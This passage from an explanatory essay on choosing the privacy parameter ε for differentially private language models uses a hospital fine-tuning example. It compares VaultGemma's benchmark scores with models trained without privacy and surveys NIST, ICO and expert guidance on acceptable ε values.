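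McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well at ε ≈ 10 could take data from a billion people. *VaultGemma* reports a model of that size at ε ≤ 2, but its guarantee protects single sequences, and the 13 trillion training tokens make up nearly 13 billion of them. Training used batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, or roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter. The table compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy, one recent and one from 2019.

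| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores well below Gemma 3 on three of the four tests, and it also falls behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so privacy probably does not account for the whole gap. VaultGemma's ε also might not meet the hospital's standard. At ε = 2, the guarantee limits the risk to 0.07% for a door code in one sequence, but only to 4% for a code in three.

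The hospital would fine-tune an existing model, a case McKenna and colleagues leave for future work. In Chua and colleagues' experiments on the Enron emails, about two thirds of the performance lost at ε = 1 was already lost at ε = 8, so a hospital willing to accept ε = 8 might get the far stronger guarantee of ε = 1 without losing much more.

### Official guidance

Some organisations have used much larger values of ε than early advice recommended. Kazan and Reiter quote recommendations of 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1, but Apple later used ε = 14 and the US Census Bureau used the equivalent of 17.14 for its 2020 redistricting data.

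Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, described ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases and the range from 1 to 20 as less clear. They called the choice of ε an open research question and considered the privacy unit in many ways more important. The unit matters in the hospital example too, where at ε = 1 the limit for the diagnosis is 14% if it is in one record but 95% if it is in three. Near and Darais also recommended Gaussian differential privacy and similar definitions over (ε, δ), because these rule out a complete leak.

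The final version (Near, Darais et al., 2025) replaced the draft in March 2025. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) examines how the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines apply to trained models. It describes NIST's values for ε as loose starting points and still raises the question of which conditions allow a differential privacy guarantee to support a finding that a model is anonymous.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office sets no threshold either. In guidance that is under review after a change in the law, it tells organisations to tune differential privacy case by case. They should consider how sensitive the information is, how many people are in the data and how many queries they expect over its lifetime, and adjust the privacy budget until the remaining risk is remote. This is close to the procedure above, but the regulator does not put a number on "remote", so the hospital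 would have to propose a τ and defend it.

Experts disagree about a general range for ε. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned values from 0.001 to 20. Many considered 4 or less ideal, while two found values up to 10 reasonable. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any ε other than 0 has a clear interpretation, and warns that developers may use the label "differential privacy" to suggest a protection that large values do not provide. The warning is fair, but an ε of 1.5 does have a definite meaning for the door code once the hospital has stated κ, τ and the number of records.

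NIST is also considering a public registry of differential privacy deployments, which Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. They observe that engineers already use scattered lists of published ε values as benchmarks, and hope that a registry that includes the reasons for each choice will lead to better norms. The reasons would matter more to the hospital than the values, because an ε that another organisation chose for single records and hard-to-guess secrets could be far too high for diagnoses that recur throughout a patient's file.
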